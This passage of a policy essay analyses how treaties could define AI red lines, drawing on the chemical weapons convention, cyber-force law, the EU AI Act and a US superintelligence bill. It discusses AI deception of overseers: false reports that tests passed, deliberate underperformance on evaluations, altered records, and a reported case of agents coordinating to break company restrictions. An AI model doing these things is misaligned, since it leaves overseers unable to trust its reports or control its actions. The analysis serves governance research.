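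The labels are imperfect too. On 150 examples that people checked by hand, the automated pipeline's labels matched theirs 86.4 percent of the time. That is good enough to compare a model at 27 percent with one at 63 percent, but a weak basis for ruling that a model at 51 percent had crossed a 50 percent limit.

xAI did adopt a limit of 50 percent. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the company released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent a week after publishing a framework with that limit. xAI explained that the model was meant for coding and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The company's definition of lying also differs from its test. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true", but relies on MASK to measure it. xAI's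 *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results from a modified version of the benchmark, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports results from a version named MASK-Rectified. There may be good reasons for changing the test, but scores from different versions are hard to compare. A treaty that used such a score would need someone other than the developer to control the questions.

### Does deception require intention?

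People who want intention in the definition worry that every error would otherwise become a breach. General-purpose models have millions of users and make mistakes, some of them systematic, so a definition based only on observable behavior could put every developer in violation on the day of release. Errors and deception also need different remedies, so a rule that treated them alike would direct inspectors to the wrong problem. Chen, Fang and colleagues argue that hallucination, where a model makes things up because it lacks ability, calls for better data and training, while deception calls for adversarial testing and governance.

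The opposing view is that nobody can prove intention in a machine. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, a separate survey with the same main title, note that it is controversial whether today's systems have beliefs, desires or goals. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs "as a way of promoting an outcome different than seeking the truth". Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. The evaluators were worse off whether or not the system intended anything, so a pattern of causing false beliefs might matter more than a motive.

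It is hard to define deception by function without referring to the system's mind. In their survey, Chen, Fang and colleagues set three conditions for deception: the receiver's action benefits the system or could do so, the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the system's own. The third condition assumes that the system has beliefs. The first requires deciding what benefits a computer program. If a high rating in training counts as a benefit, an invented reference that pleases the raters starts to look like deception, although they want to treat hallucination separately.

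Fraud law has dealt with a similar problem for centuries, since courts cannot observe human intentions either. In English law since *Derry v Peek* (1889), a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knew it was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. Speakers rarely confess, so judges infer a speaker's state of mind from what the speaker had read, stood to gain and whether the speaker destroyed records. Since *Twyne's Case* (1601), courts have also looked for signs, called badges of fraud, when debtors move property out of their creditors' reach. The signs in that case included secrecy and the debtor's continuing to shear sheep he had signed over. California's SB 53 already borrows from the law of human conduct, since part of its definition of catastrophic risk covers acts that would amount to certain crimes, including theft by false pretence, "if the conduct had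 been committed by a human".

A cover-up is weaker evidence of intention in a language model than in a person. A person who shreds documents probably fears what is in them, and judges know this from their experience of other people. A language model might produce a cover-up because its training text contains thousands of stories about cover-ups. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible" on the basis of seven study assessments, partly because they could not tell goal-directed deception from pattern matching under artificial prompts. However, evaluators can put a model in the same situation a hundred times with one fact changed, which no court can do with a defendant. This is essentially the intention test that Sahbane and colleagues apply to their game. For example, if an agent falsely reports that its code passed the tests, evaluators can rerun the task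 after telling it that its work will be accepted whether or not the code passes. If the false reports stop, they probably served to get the work accepted.

Sahbane and colleagues could check every possible situation because their games were tiny, and they warn that this may not be feasible in larger games. It is impossible for a commercial model, which may also behave differently if it detects that a rerun is a test. Investigators can therefore sometimes find evidence of intention, but it is a poor condition to require for every breach.

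A rule can excuse honest errors without a test of intention if it requires that the system held information contradicting what it led the overseer to believe. An agent that saw a test fail and reported a pass meets this condition, but a model that relied on an outdated drug list does not. The condition resembles the knowledge requirement in fraud law and is far easier to check than intention. Evidence of intention can still affect how serious a case is and who should be held responsible.

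### A model clause

The clause below covers only deception of overseers because the other red lines depend on what overseers are told. Lies to the public would need a separate rule, with exceptions for fiction, persuasion and ordinary secrecy.

1. An AI system deceives an overseer when it gives the overseer a false picture of its abilities, actions or instructions while holding information that contradicts that picture. An overseer is a person or body responsible for testing, monitoring or approving the system.
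2. A false picture can come from a false statement, a misleading true one, an altered record, or a test result below what the system achieves under otherwise identical conditions.
3. A system holds information if it acts on that information during the same task or gives it consistently in reply to neutral questions.
4. The truth must be something that would probably have changed a decision to approve, restrict or investigate the system.
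5. The false picture must recur in at least five of 100 reruns of the situation. One occurrence is enough if the system also altered or deleted a record that it had orders to keep.
6. Conduct in an exercise designed to provoke deception does not count if the overseer approved the exercise in writing beforehand.

The clause does not cover the honest error, which fails to meet paragraph 3, or the story and the press statement, which mislead nobody who oversees the system. A lie to a regulator is covered even if the company ordered its model to tell it, because the clause has no exception for instructions. The misleading true answer and the deliberately poor test result are also covered. A false report that a task is finished counts if the task mattered to oversight, for example if an agent claims to have run safety tests it skipped. Paragraph 6 makes the exemption depend on a document written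 before the test, which is harder to adjust later than a description of the test's purpose.

The clause still gives the wrong result in some cases. The system that learned to convince its evaluators would escape if it held no information contradicting its wrong answers. The clause could also unfairly catch an agent that forgets. Bengio and colleagues note that agents lose track of their progress on longer tasks. An agent might respond to a failed test early in a job and then, hours later, report a pass because it no longer has access to the result. Because it acted on that result during the same task, paragraph 3 treats its report as deception if the mistake recurs. Drafters could require that the information was still available to the agent when it reported, but developers could then avoid liability by giving their agents short memories.

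The clause also doesn't cover rare lies that leave the records intact. A system that makes a million reports a day and lies in one of every 1,000 would mislead its overseers 1,000 times a day while staying well below the limit of five in 100. Drafters could lower the limit to one in 1,000, but evaluators would then need to rerun the same situation about 3,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one lie.

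## Banning by purpose or banning by list

A clause can directly describe conduct such as self-replication or deception, but a red line on weapons or superintelligence has to cover a class of objects, including ones nobody has built yet. Treaty drafters have two main ways to do this. They can list the forbidden items, or they can ban everything in the class except what serves permitted purposes, which is known as the general purpose criterion.

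Supporters of AI red lines often cite weapons treaties as a model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of red lines partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than manageable. The chemical and biological treaties are worded less absolutely than this suggests, because most of the substances they cover also have peaceful uses.

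### How the chemical weapons ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and binds 193 states. They promise never to develop, produce, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and Article II defines the term.

The definition starts with toxic chemicals, meaning any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. How the chemical was produced doesn't matter. This class is huge and includes chlorine and many medicines. The definition then adds precursors, the ingredients that react at any stage of a toxic chemical's production.

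In the text on the legal reference site Lewik, toxic chemicals and their precursors are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception lasts only while "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't rely on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. The definition also covers munitions and equipment specifically designed for use with these chemicals. The parts count "together or separately", so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon too.

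A water company with 50 tonnes of chlorine is within the exception because it intends to disinfect water and needs about that much. If an army puts one cylinder of the same chlorine into a bomb, the cylinder is a chemical weapon. A research institute with two tonnes of the nerve agent sarin also falls outside the exception, even if its director says the sarin is for research, because no research needs that much. The holder must have both a permitted purpose and a quantity that fits it, so an adjudicator can sometimes find a breach without proving intent.

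The convention also has three lists, called schedules, that determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and VX. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which factories use in large amounts to make plastics. The schedules impose some limits of their own, such as a cap of one tonne on all the Schedule 1 chemicals a state holds. But they don't narrow the ban, although many people take them for the list of banned chemicals. The ban also covers chemicals that aren't on any schedule, such as chlorine, when they are used as weapons.

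The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a model UN conference, describes regular visits to declared sites, a network of designated laboratories, and challenge inspections. A state can request a challenge inspection if it suspects another of cheating, but no state has ever done so.

### Novichok

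Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, one of the programme's scientists, exposed it in the early 1990s, before states signed the convention in 1993, but the schedules still left these agents out. The schedules describe most nerve agents as families of related molecules, and the Novichoks fall outside every listed family because they have a different chemical group attached to the phosphorus atom. As late as 2013, the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

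On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed in Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. Someone had put a Novichok agent on his front door handle. A police officer also fell ill, and all three survived. In April, laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. In June a local man, Charlie Rowley, gave his partner Dawn Sturgess a perfume bottle he had found. It contained the same agent, and she died in July. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

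Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the poison was a chemical weapon as soon as somebody made it to kill people, even though the convention's schedules didn't list it. If the convention had banned only listed chemicals, the poison would have been legal to make. The gap in the schedules did affect inspections, because states had no duty to declare small stocks of these agents and routine inspectors had no reason to look for them.

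The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two Novichok families in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal. The parties adopted additions from both proposals on 27 November 2019. These were the first changes ever made to the schedules, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Less than eleven weeks later, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled two of the new entries but was not on the list. The purpose test covered it without any change to the text. Poisoners may design a substance to fall just outside a list, but a list can also go out of date without anyone trying to evade it.

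### A purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows that a purpose test achieves little on its own. It bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It has no list of agents and no inspection body. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

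The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding part of it in a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role only in 1992. The programme plainly violated the treaty, but a fermenter for making vaccines looks much like one for making weapons, and nobody had the right to go inside and check.

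In the late 1990s, the CIA built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to test how well it would work, and considered this defensive research. The treaty allows germs for protective purposes, but its separate ban on delivery devices has no such exception. US government lawyers disagreed about whether the project was legal.

Permitted purposes can be just as hard to define in the chemical treaty. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and more than 120 hostages died. The treaty permits law enforcement, but the parties took until 2021 to decide, by a vote, that using such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with that purpose.

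### What "type and quantity" could mean for a model

A list of forbidden AI systems would become outdated faster than a list of chemicals. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify in advance how their systems might fail, which is far harder for AI systems that perform many tasks in open-ended settings. Anyone drafting a list has to predict what will be dangerous, and a drafter in 2020 would probably have missed most of the abilities that worry governments now.

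The problem with a purpose test is that the developer of a general-purpose model can truthfully say it is for writing, programming, chemistry homework and many other things. If those purposes are permitted, the exception covers nearly every commercial model, including one that would also help a poisoner. An adjudicator would need facts that contradict the stated purpose, as in the sarin example.

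Quantity is hard to apply to AI. Two tonnes of sarin are more dangerous than two grams, but someone with a single copy of a model's weights can make as many more as they like. Training compute is a quantity, but it roughly indicates a model's capability rather than its purpose. The amount of use is better evidence of purpose. If a company sells a homework assistant and 5,000 instances of it spend a month working on ways to make a virus more infectious, the company owes an explanation.

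Type is more promising, at least for specialised systems. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug discovery company, described an experiment in which they changed the scoring in software that proposed new molecules, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and some that it predicted would be deadlier. An inspector could have told which version was running by reading the scoring rule. Training data, the tools a scaffold provides and the removal of safeguards can provide similar evidence.

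A user can switch a general-purpose model from medicine to poison by typing a different request, without changing the weights. The evidence of purpose is therefore in the usage logs, access rules and safeguards, so a purpose test works better on a deployed system than on a model by itself. It works worst on open-weight models, because people who run them on their own computers have no duty to keep logs and can remove the safeguards.

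### The EU's list of banned practices

The EU's AI Act uses the other technique. As adopted in 2024, its Article 5 lists eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
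- inferring emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
- live biometric identification by police in public places.

Companies have had to comply since February 2025. That month the European Commission published guidelines of about 140 pages on what the eight items mean. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but they contain worked examples, which most proposed red lines lack. For instance, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but it may do so with customers, because the ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and education. The ban can apply to software that infers emotions from how somebody types, because typing patterns are biometric data, but it does not apply to software that infers them from the words alone.

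With a list, a call centre manager can check whether emotion recognition software is banned before buying it, which a purpose test alone would not allow. But the exceptions still depend on purpose. Emotion recognition at work is legal for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live facial recognition to search for certain victims or suspects or to prevent an attack. A company that says it monitors stress for safety would raise the same question about its true purpose as a laboratory that says it keeps sarin for research.

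The list also reflects what worried European legislators when they wrote it. No item specifically addresses self-replication, weapons or deceiving overseers. The Commission must review the list every year, but changing it takes new legislation. Because the items describe practices, they are hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which could carry out several of them at a user's request. The guidelines therefore call for providers to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

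### The American superintelligence bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

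Neither part of the definition depends on the system's intended use, and both are hard to apply. "Human" performance could mean that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, and nobody can directly test whether a system could destroy humanity. The wording has also changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That version would have covered much weaker systems.

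To stop systems before they meet that definition, the bill also bans those with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of these, characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification.

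Reason objects that this would outlaw the leading systems already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was used in research.

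The wording supports the objection. The phrase "greatly accelerate" and the other five traits would still apply even if the sponsors argued that "automate the process" means the whole process, from the first idea to the finished model, and that today's systems automate only parts of it. Deceiving humans is probably the broadest trait. Given the MASK results, a ban on that ability could cover almost every chatbot. Because the bill also bans possession, it could reach anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and a developer whose own tests had revealed a listed trait would struggle to claim ignorance.

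The Chemical Weapons Convention can cover precursors as broadly as the bill does because its exception for permitted purposes protects users such as ink makers. In the bill's wording, as Reason quotes it, one trait is enough to make a system a precursor, whatever the system is for.

The sponsors argue that today's systems are part of the danger. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It also says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Casar told reporters that letting companies set limits by their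 own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that AI company employees, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, endorsed the bill.

This is a serious argument for acting before superintelligence exists, but it doesn't show that every system with one listed trait should be illegal. The sponsors seem to expect something milder. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and under the sponsors' early summary the new agency would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that developers could remove a trait and keep the rest of the system. Removal might work for some knowledge of weapons, but it is less plausible for AI research, which consists largely of programming, reading papers and running experiments,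 the same skills that customers pay for.

### A purpose clause that prohibits and a list that triggers inspection

The six traits are a reasonable basis for deciding which systems to inspect, but a poor one for deciding which to ban. The following design borrows the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

1. A hazardous system is an AI system that could give people substantial help in causing mass deaths, or could cause mass deaths by its own actions.
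2. Nobody may develop, keep or run a hazardous system except for a permitted purpose, and only while its training, tools, safeguards and scale are consistent with that purpose.
3. Permitted purposes are research, medicine, education, commerce, and protection against the harms in paragraph 1. None of them includes causing those harms or helping others to cause them.
4. An annex lists features that oblige a developer to declare a system and admit inspectors. A listed feature does not make a system illegal, and the absence of one does not make it legal.
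5. The parties may change the annex by a two-thirds vote, with effect after 60 days.
6. If a developer fails to declare a system with a listed feature, the developer must prove that the system complies with paragraph 2.

The first annex could contain the bill's six traits and its figure of 10^25 operations. Developers would then have to declare today's leading models, but no model would be illegal merely because it could speed up AI research. This would answer most of Reason's objection and give the sponsors an outside check on systems that companies now mostly assess themselves. Paragraph 5 sets out a quick procedure because several generations of models would appear in 27 months, the length of the delay after Salisbury.

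A general assistant might know enough biology to help with a dangerous virus. Commerce is a permitted purpose, so the dispute would be about safeguards. If strangers can get the dangerous help by rewording a request, the safeguards are inadequate for a product sold to the public, though they might be adequate in a closed laboratory with ten vetted users. Inspectors might accept one experiment that reversed the drug discovery software's scoring to study the danger, but not a permanent service that sold the results.

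The AI counterpart of Novichok might be a small model trained on weapons notes using a method no drafter anticipated. It would have none of the listed features, so nobody would have to declare it, but paragraph 2 would still ban it. Enforcing the ban would depend on a whistleblower or an intelligence service exposing the model, and then on a state demanding an inspection.

The design handles loss of control badly. Suppose a company builds a system far more capable than its own staff because it sincerely wants to cure cancer. The design permits this purpose, but the system might not do what the company intended. Only the requirement that safeguards be consistent with the purpose restrains the company. If the sponsors are right that nobody can control such a system, no safeguards could meet that requirement, whatever the purpose, and a ban without a purpose exception would be clearer.

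A draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that opposes building superintelligence, takes this approach. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. It also provides that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an adjudicator would only have to establish that the developer had exceeded the limits without authorisation. However, a weather agency that trained too large a forecasting model would be treated as pursuing superintelligence, with no obvious way to prove otherwise. Paragraph 6 would let the agency defend itself, which is fairer, but a developer with a plausible story could continue while the adjudicator considered it.

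## Defining a line by the harm done

Drafters can define a red line by the damage, such as 50 deaths or a national power cut, whatever kind of AI system causes it. A purpose test and a list both classify the system before anything has gone wrong. The most practice with harm-based lines comes from the law on cyber operations, because states have had to apply a ban on force written in 1945 to computer code.

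### From armed bands to computer code

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence for a state that suffers an "armed attack". The Charter does not define "force" or "armed attack".

In 1986 the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from lesser ones. Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting the contras, a rebel army, and the United States replied that it was defending El Salvador, which faced rebels of its own, against Nicaragua. The court ruled that sending an armed band across a border is an armed attack if the operation, "because of its scale and effects", would have been an armed attack rather than "a mere frontier incident" had regular troops carried it out. Giving rebels weapons is not an armed attack, though it may still be a use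 of force.

The question returned in 2007, when hostile cyber operations, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia. Government lawyers could not say whether this was force, let alone an armed attack that would oblige other NATO members to help, according to Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn then convened a group of experts under Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law. They published the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* in 2013 and an expanded edition, Tallinn Manual 2.0, in 2017. Neither is binding, but many governments draw on them. Three rules in the second edition define an operation by its effects:

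- Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one.
- Under Rule 71, scale and effects also determine whether it is an armed attack.
- Under Rule 92, which applies during wars, a cyber attack is an operation "reasonably expected" to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects.

A state whose conduct meets the threshold in Rule 69 has violated the Charter. If the conduct also meets the threshold in Rule 71, the victim has the right to respond with force. Rule 92 determines when a military commander must follow the rules on attacks, such as the duty to call off an operation that would do excessive harm to civilians.

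### Eight factors and one worm

Comparing a cyber operation to a bomb works well when the operation causes an explosion. For less obvious cases, the experts adapted a list of factors that Schmitt had proposed in an article in the late 1990s. The experts expect governments to consider these factors when judging an operation, but the factors are not a legal test in themselves.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, shows how the factors work. At Iran's Natanz plant it changed the speed of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while operators saw normal readings. Shahaf, in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, describes the damage as serious and irreversible. The worm also reached about 100,000 other computers, where it did very little. A rule based on effects would mostly exclude those infections, even though each one would have counted under a rule against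 unauthorised copying.

| Factor | What it adds | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Separates injury and destruction from inconvenience | Wrecked perhaps 1,000 centrifuges, but killed nobody |
| Immediacy | Sudden harm leaves no time to settle the dispute peacefully | Weak, since the worm worked over months |
| Directness | Links the harm to the operation and not to later choices by other people | Strong, since the code itself drove the machines until they failed |
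| Invasiveness | Entering a well-guarded system is more threatening | Strong, since the plant's controls were not connected to the internet |
| Measurability | Harm that people can count is easier to prove and compare | Partial, since inspectors saw machines removed but Iran published no total |
| Military character | A link to military operations makes an act look more like force | Weak, since no armed forces openly took part |
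| State involvement | The ban on force covers only states | Probable, though no government has admitted it |
| Presumptive legality | Leaves out acts that states generally tolerate, such as spying and economic pressure | No such presumption protects sabotage |

Severity is the only factor that can settle a case alone. *Elements of Use of Force*, a chapter on the same law, says directness depends on the number of steps between act and harm, not the time that passes, so a delayed effect can still be direct. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) singles out measurability as particularly difficult for cyber operations.

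The manual's experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, because it destroyed equipment. Only some thought the damage was grave enough to make it an armed attack as well. If they were right and a state was responsible, Iran could lawfully have used necessary and proportionate force in self-defence. The United States treats the two thresholds as the same, which Schmitt and Pakkam call an outlier position. On the American view, whoever launched Stuxnet would therefore have needed a self-defence argument of their own.

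Most of these factors could help an adjudicator classify harm done by AI, but military character and state involvement would be misleading. A model that poisons a city's water is no less dangerous because a private company runs it. (Whether a state answers for that company is a separate question.)

### When nothing breaks

Ransomware, which scrambles files until the owner pays, can close a hospital without damaging any machines. Governments disagree about how to classify such operations. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a collection of national positions, notes that the UN Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to extend its ban on force beyond armed force. Trade sanctions have therefore never counted as force, however much harm they do.

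States differ on whether a cyber operation without physical effects can be a use of force. France does not rule it out, and would look at the operation's origin, its target and how far it intruded. The Netherlands also does not rule it out for an operation with a "very serious financial or economic impact". Norway goes further and gives the example of viruses that sabotage a country's banks, while Denmark mentions the breakdown of a state's financial system. Italy calls operations that only disable systems "controversial", and lawyers at the US Defense Department compare the physical harm with that of a missile or a mine. As of 2022, CCDCOE found little state practice that treated non-destructive operations as force, and no victim had called one a use of force.

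States are also divided on the narrower question of what counts as an attack during a war. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found 24 states that mention the term "attack" in their published positions. Twelve count at least some operations that disable a system without damaging it as attacks, six require an attack to have physical effects or something close to them, and six have not decided. Israel, for example, counts a power cut at a military airfield if it is expected to make an aircraft crash, but not the power cut alone. Japan counts disabling a medical institution, and Costa Rica says ransomware could qualify.

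States have a similar dispute over deleted data. Of the 11 states that have addressed whether data is an "object" that the law protects, seven say it is, two say it isn't and two want more study. If an army's software erased a country's social security records without physically harming anyone, some governments would consider this an attack on civilian property and others would not.

Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid much of this by stating which losses count. For instance, they could include any failure of a hospital, power or payment system that lasts more than 24 hours, and count the cost of restoring lost data as financial damage. The 24-hour threshold would be debatable, but everyone could apply it the same way.

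### Harm thresholds in AI rules

The cyber red line in the IDAIS statement rules out any AI system that can carry out cyberattacks on its own and cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" by doing so. The statement does not specify how large a loss must be to count as serious, or for whom. A theft of $50,000 could ruin a family business, while a large bank might not report it to its shareholders. Judging "equivalent harm" also requires a way to compare financial losses with other kinds of damage, such as deciding how many cancelled operations equal a loss of a million dollars.

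California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most capable models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. At these thresholds, one death or serious injury counts the same as about $20 million of property. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. SB 53 uses the definition mainly to decide what developers must plan for and report, and does not ban every model that poses such a risk.

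The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act, defines serious incidents partly by the harm they cause and sets deadlines for reporting them. The harms include a person's death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A single death is enough, even if the model led to it only indirectly. The code also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model exfiltrating its own weights, so it does not rely on harm alone.

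In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. It was one of the most expensive software failures in history, and the insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Suppose an AI agent with permission to release updates had made the same mistake. The IDAIS line would not apply, because an accident is not a cyberattack. The losses would exceed SB 53's figure several times over, but most were lost business, which may not be "property", and the accident fits none of SB 53's three routes. Under the EU code, the disruption was clearly serious, but engineers reversed it within days or weeks. A developer could therefore argue that the accident met none of the three definitions.

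### Relabelling, causation and small harms

A large advantage of defining a line by harm is that it covers technologies a list could miss, as the chemical schedules missed Novichok. The International Court of Justice has held that the ban on force applies whatever weapon a state uses, so the UN Charter could cover malware without an amendment. Similarly, a company would still cross the line if its AI agent killed 60 people, even if it had renamed the agent a "workflow tool" or built it with a method unknown when the treaty was signed.

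But an adjudicator must also show that the AI system caused the harm. Suppose a man releases a toxin after consulting a chatbot, two textbooks and a friend with a chemistry degree. Under SB 53's test of material contribution, someone must judge what the chatbot added, and the law excludes information already publicly available in much the same form from other sources. The EU code includes indirect causes, which makes cases easier to report. That standard would be too loose for finding a breach, because in a few years almost any large accident will have an AI system somewhere in the events that led to it.

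High thresholds also miss harm that is spread across many small incidents. A scam run by AI agents that took $400 from each of three million people would cost $1.2 billion, but a developer could describe it as three million incidents. The Tallinn experts faced the same problem with repeated minor cyberattacks. They would add the attacks together if they were related and carried out by the same attacker or by attackers acting in concert. This test would cover one criminal gang, but not thousands of unconnected users who had all found the same weakness in a model, even though the developer could have fixed it for all of them.

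The most serious objection is that the trigger comes too late. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for lines that *prevent* unacceptable risks, but a line that depends on 50 deaths can be invoked only after 50 people have died. This is tolerable for many harms, since murder laws also apply only after a death and still deter people. But deterrence requires someone left to punish and a society able to recover. A ruling on an engineered pandemic, or on a system that nobody could switch off, would come too late to have any practical use.

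### Judging harm before it happens

Supporters of an effects test can reply that it doesn't have to wait for harm to occur. Rule 92 covers operations "reasonably expected" to cause harm, so a commander who launches such an operation has carried out an attack even if the malware fails. The Tallinn experts understood "reasonably expected" to include any reasonably foreseeable consequence, which is broader than "probable". Australia also considers reasonably expected consequences, direct and indirect, in deciding whether an operation is a use of force.

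Courts have judged expectations of harm before. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what harm a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, given the information available. An attacker usually knows the target and the weapon, but a company that releases a general-purpose model doesn't know who will use it or against whom, so its forecast has to cover millions of people.

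Suppose evaluators test an AI agent on a copy of a water company's network. The agent breaks in during 60 percent of runs, and in half of those it reaches the controls that add chemicals to the water. Engineers estimate that one in ten intrusions that reach the controls would make people seriously ill before staff noticed. Each attempt therefore has a 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3 percent, chance of causing serious illness. A lawyer for the developer would say that nobody should expect a poisoning from a 3 percent chance. But if criminals made 1,000 attempts in a year, and the estimate held for each, about 30 would make people seriously ill. A treaty would have to specify whether the forecast concerns one attempt or everything likely to follow from a release.

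The first two numbers come from tests, which other evaluators can repeat. The third is a judgement, and much of the forecast depends on it. Jackson and colleagues describe how nuclear engineers developed this kind of calculation in the 1970s, breaking a reactor accident into smaller failures and estimating the probability of each. There is no agreed method for AI. SB 53 and the EU code both call for developers to assess severe risks but leave the details largely undefined, and the code calls for "state of the art" methods though experts don't agree on what these are. One adaptation of the nuclear approach produces bands of risk instead of exact probabilities and records the assumptions behind them. Bands reflect the uncertainty more honestly, but they are hard to compare with a threshold of 50 deaths.

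An adjudicator could still use a forecast if the developer had to record it before release, together with the test results, the expected number of users, the safeguards and any similar incidents. The adjudicator could then use later evidence to judge whether the forecast was careless, even though it would not have to be right. The adjudicator should judge it against what a well-informed developer would have found out, because otherwise a company could protect itself by not testing. IDAIS would go further and place the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line.

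A medical model with 100 million users might contribute to more than 50 deaths a year through wrong answers while preventing thousands. A ban based on total expected deaths would remove it from the market, while subtracting the lives saved would let a developer offset a poisoning with good diagnoses. Limiting the rule to certain routes to harm, as SB 53 does, avoids both results but requires predicting those routes.

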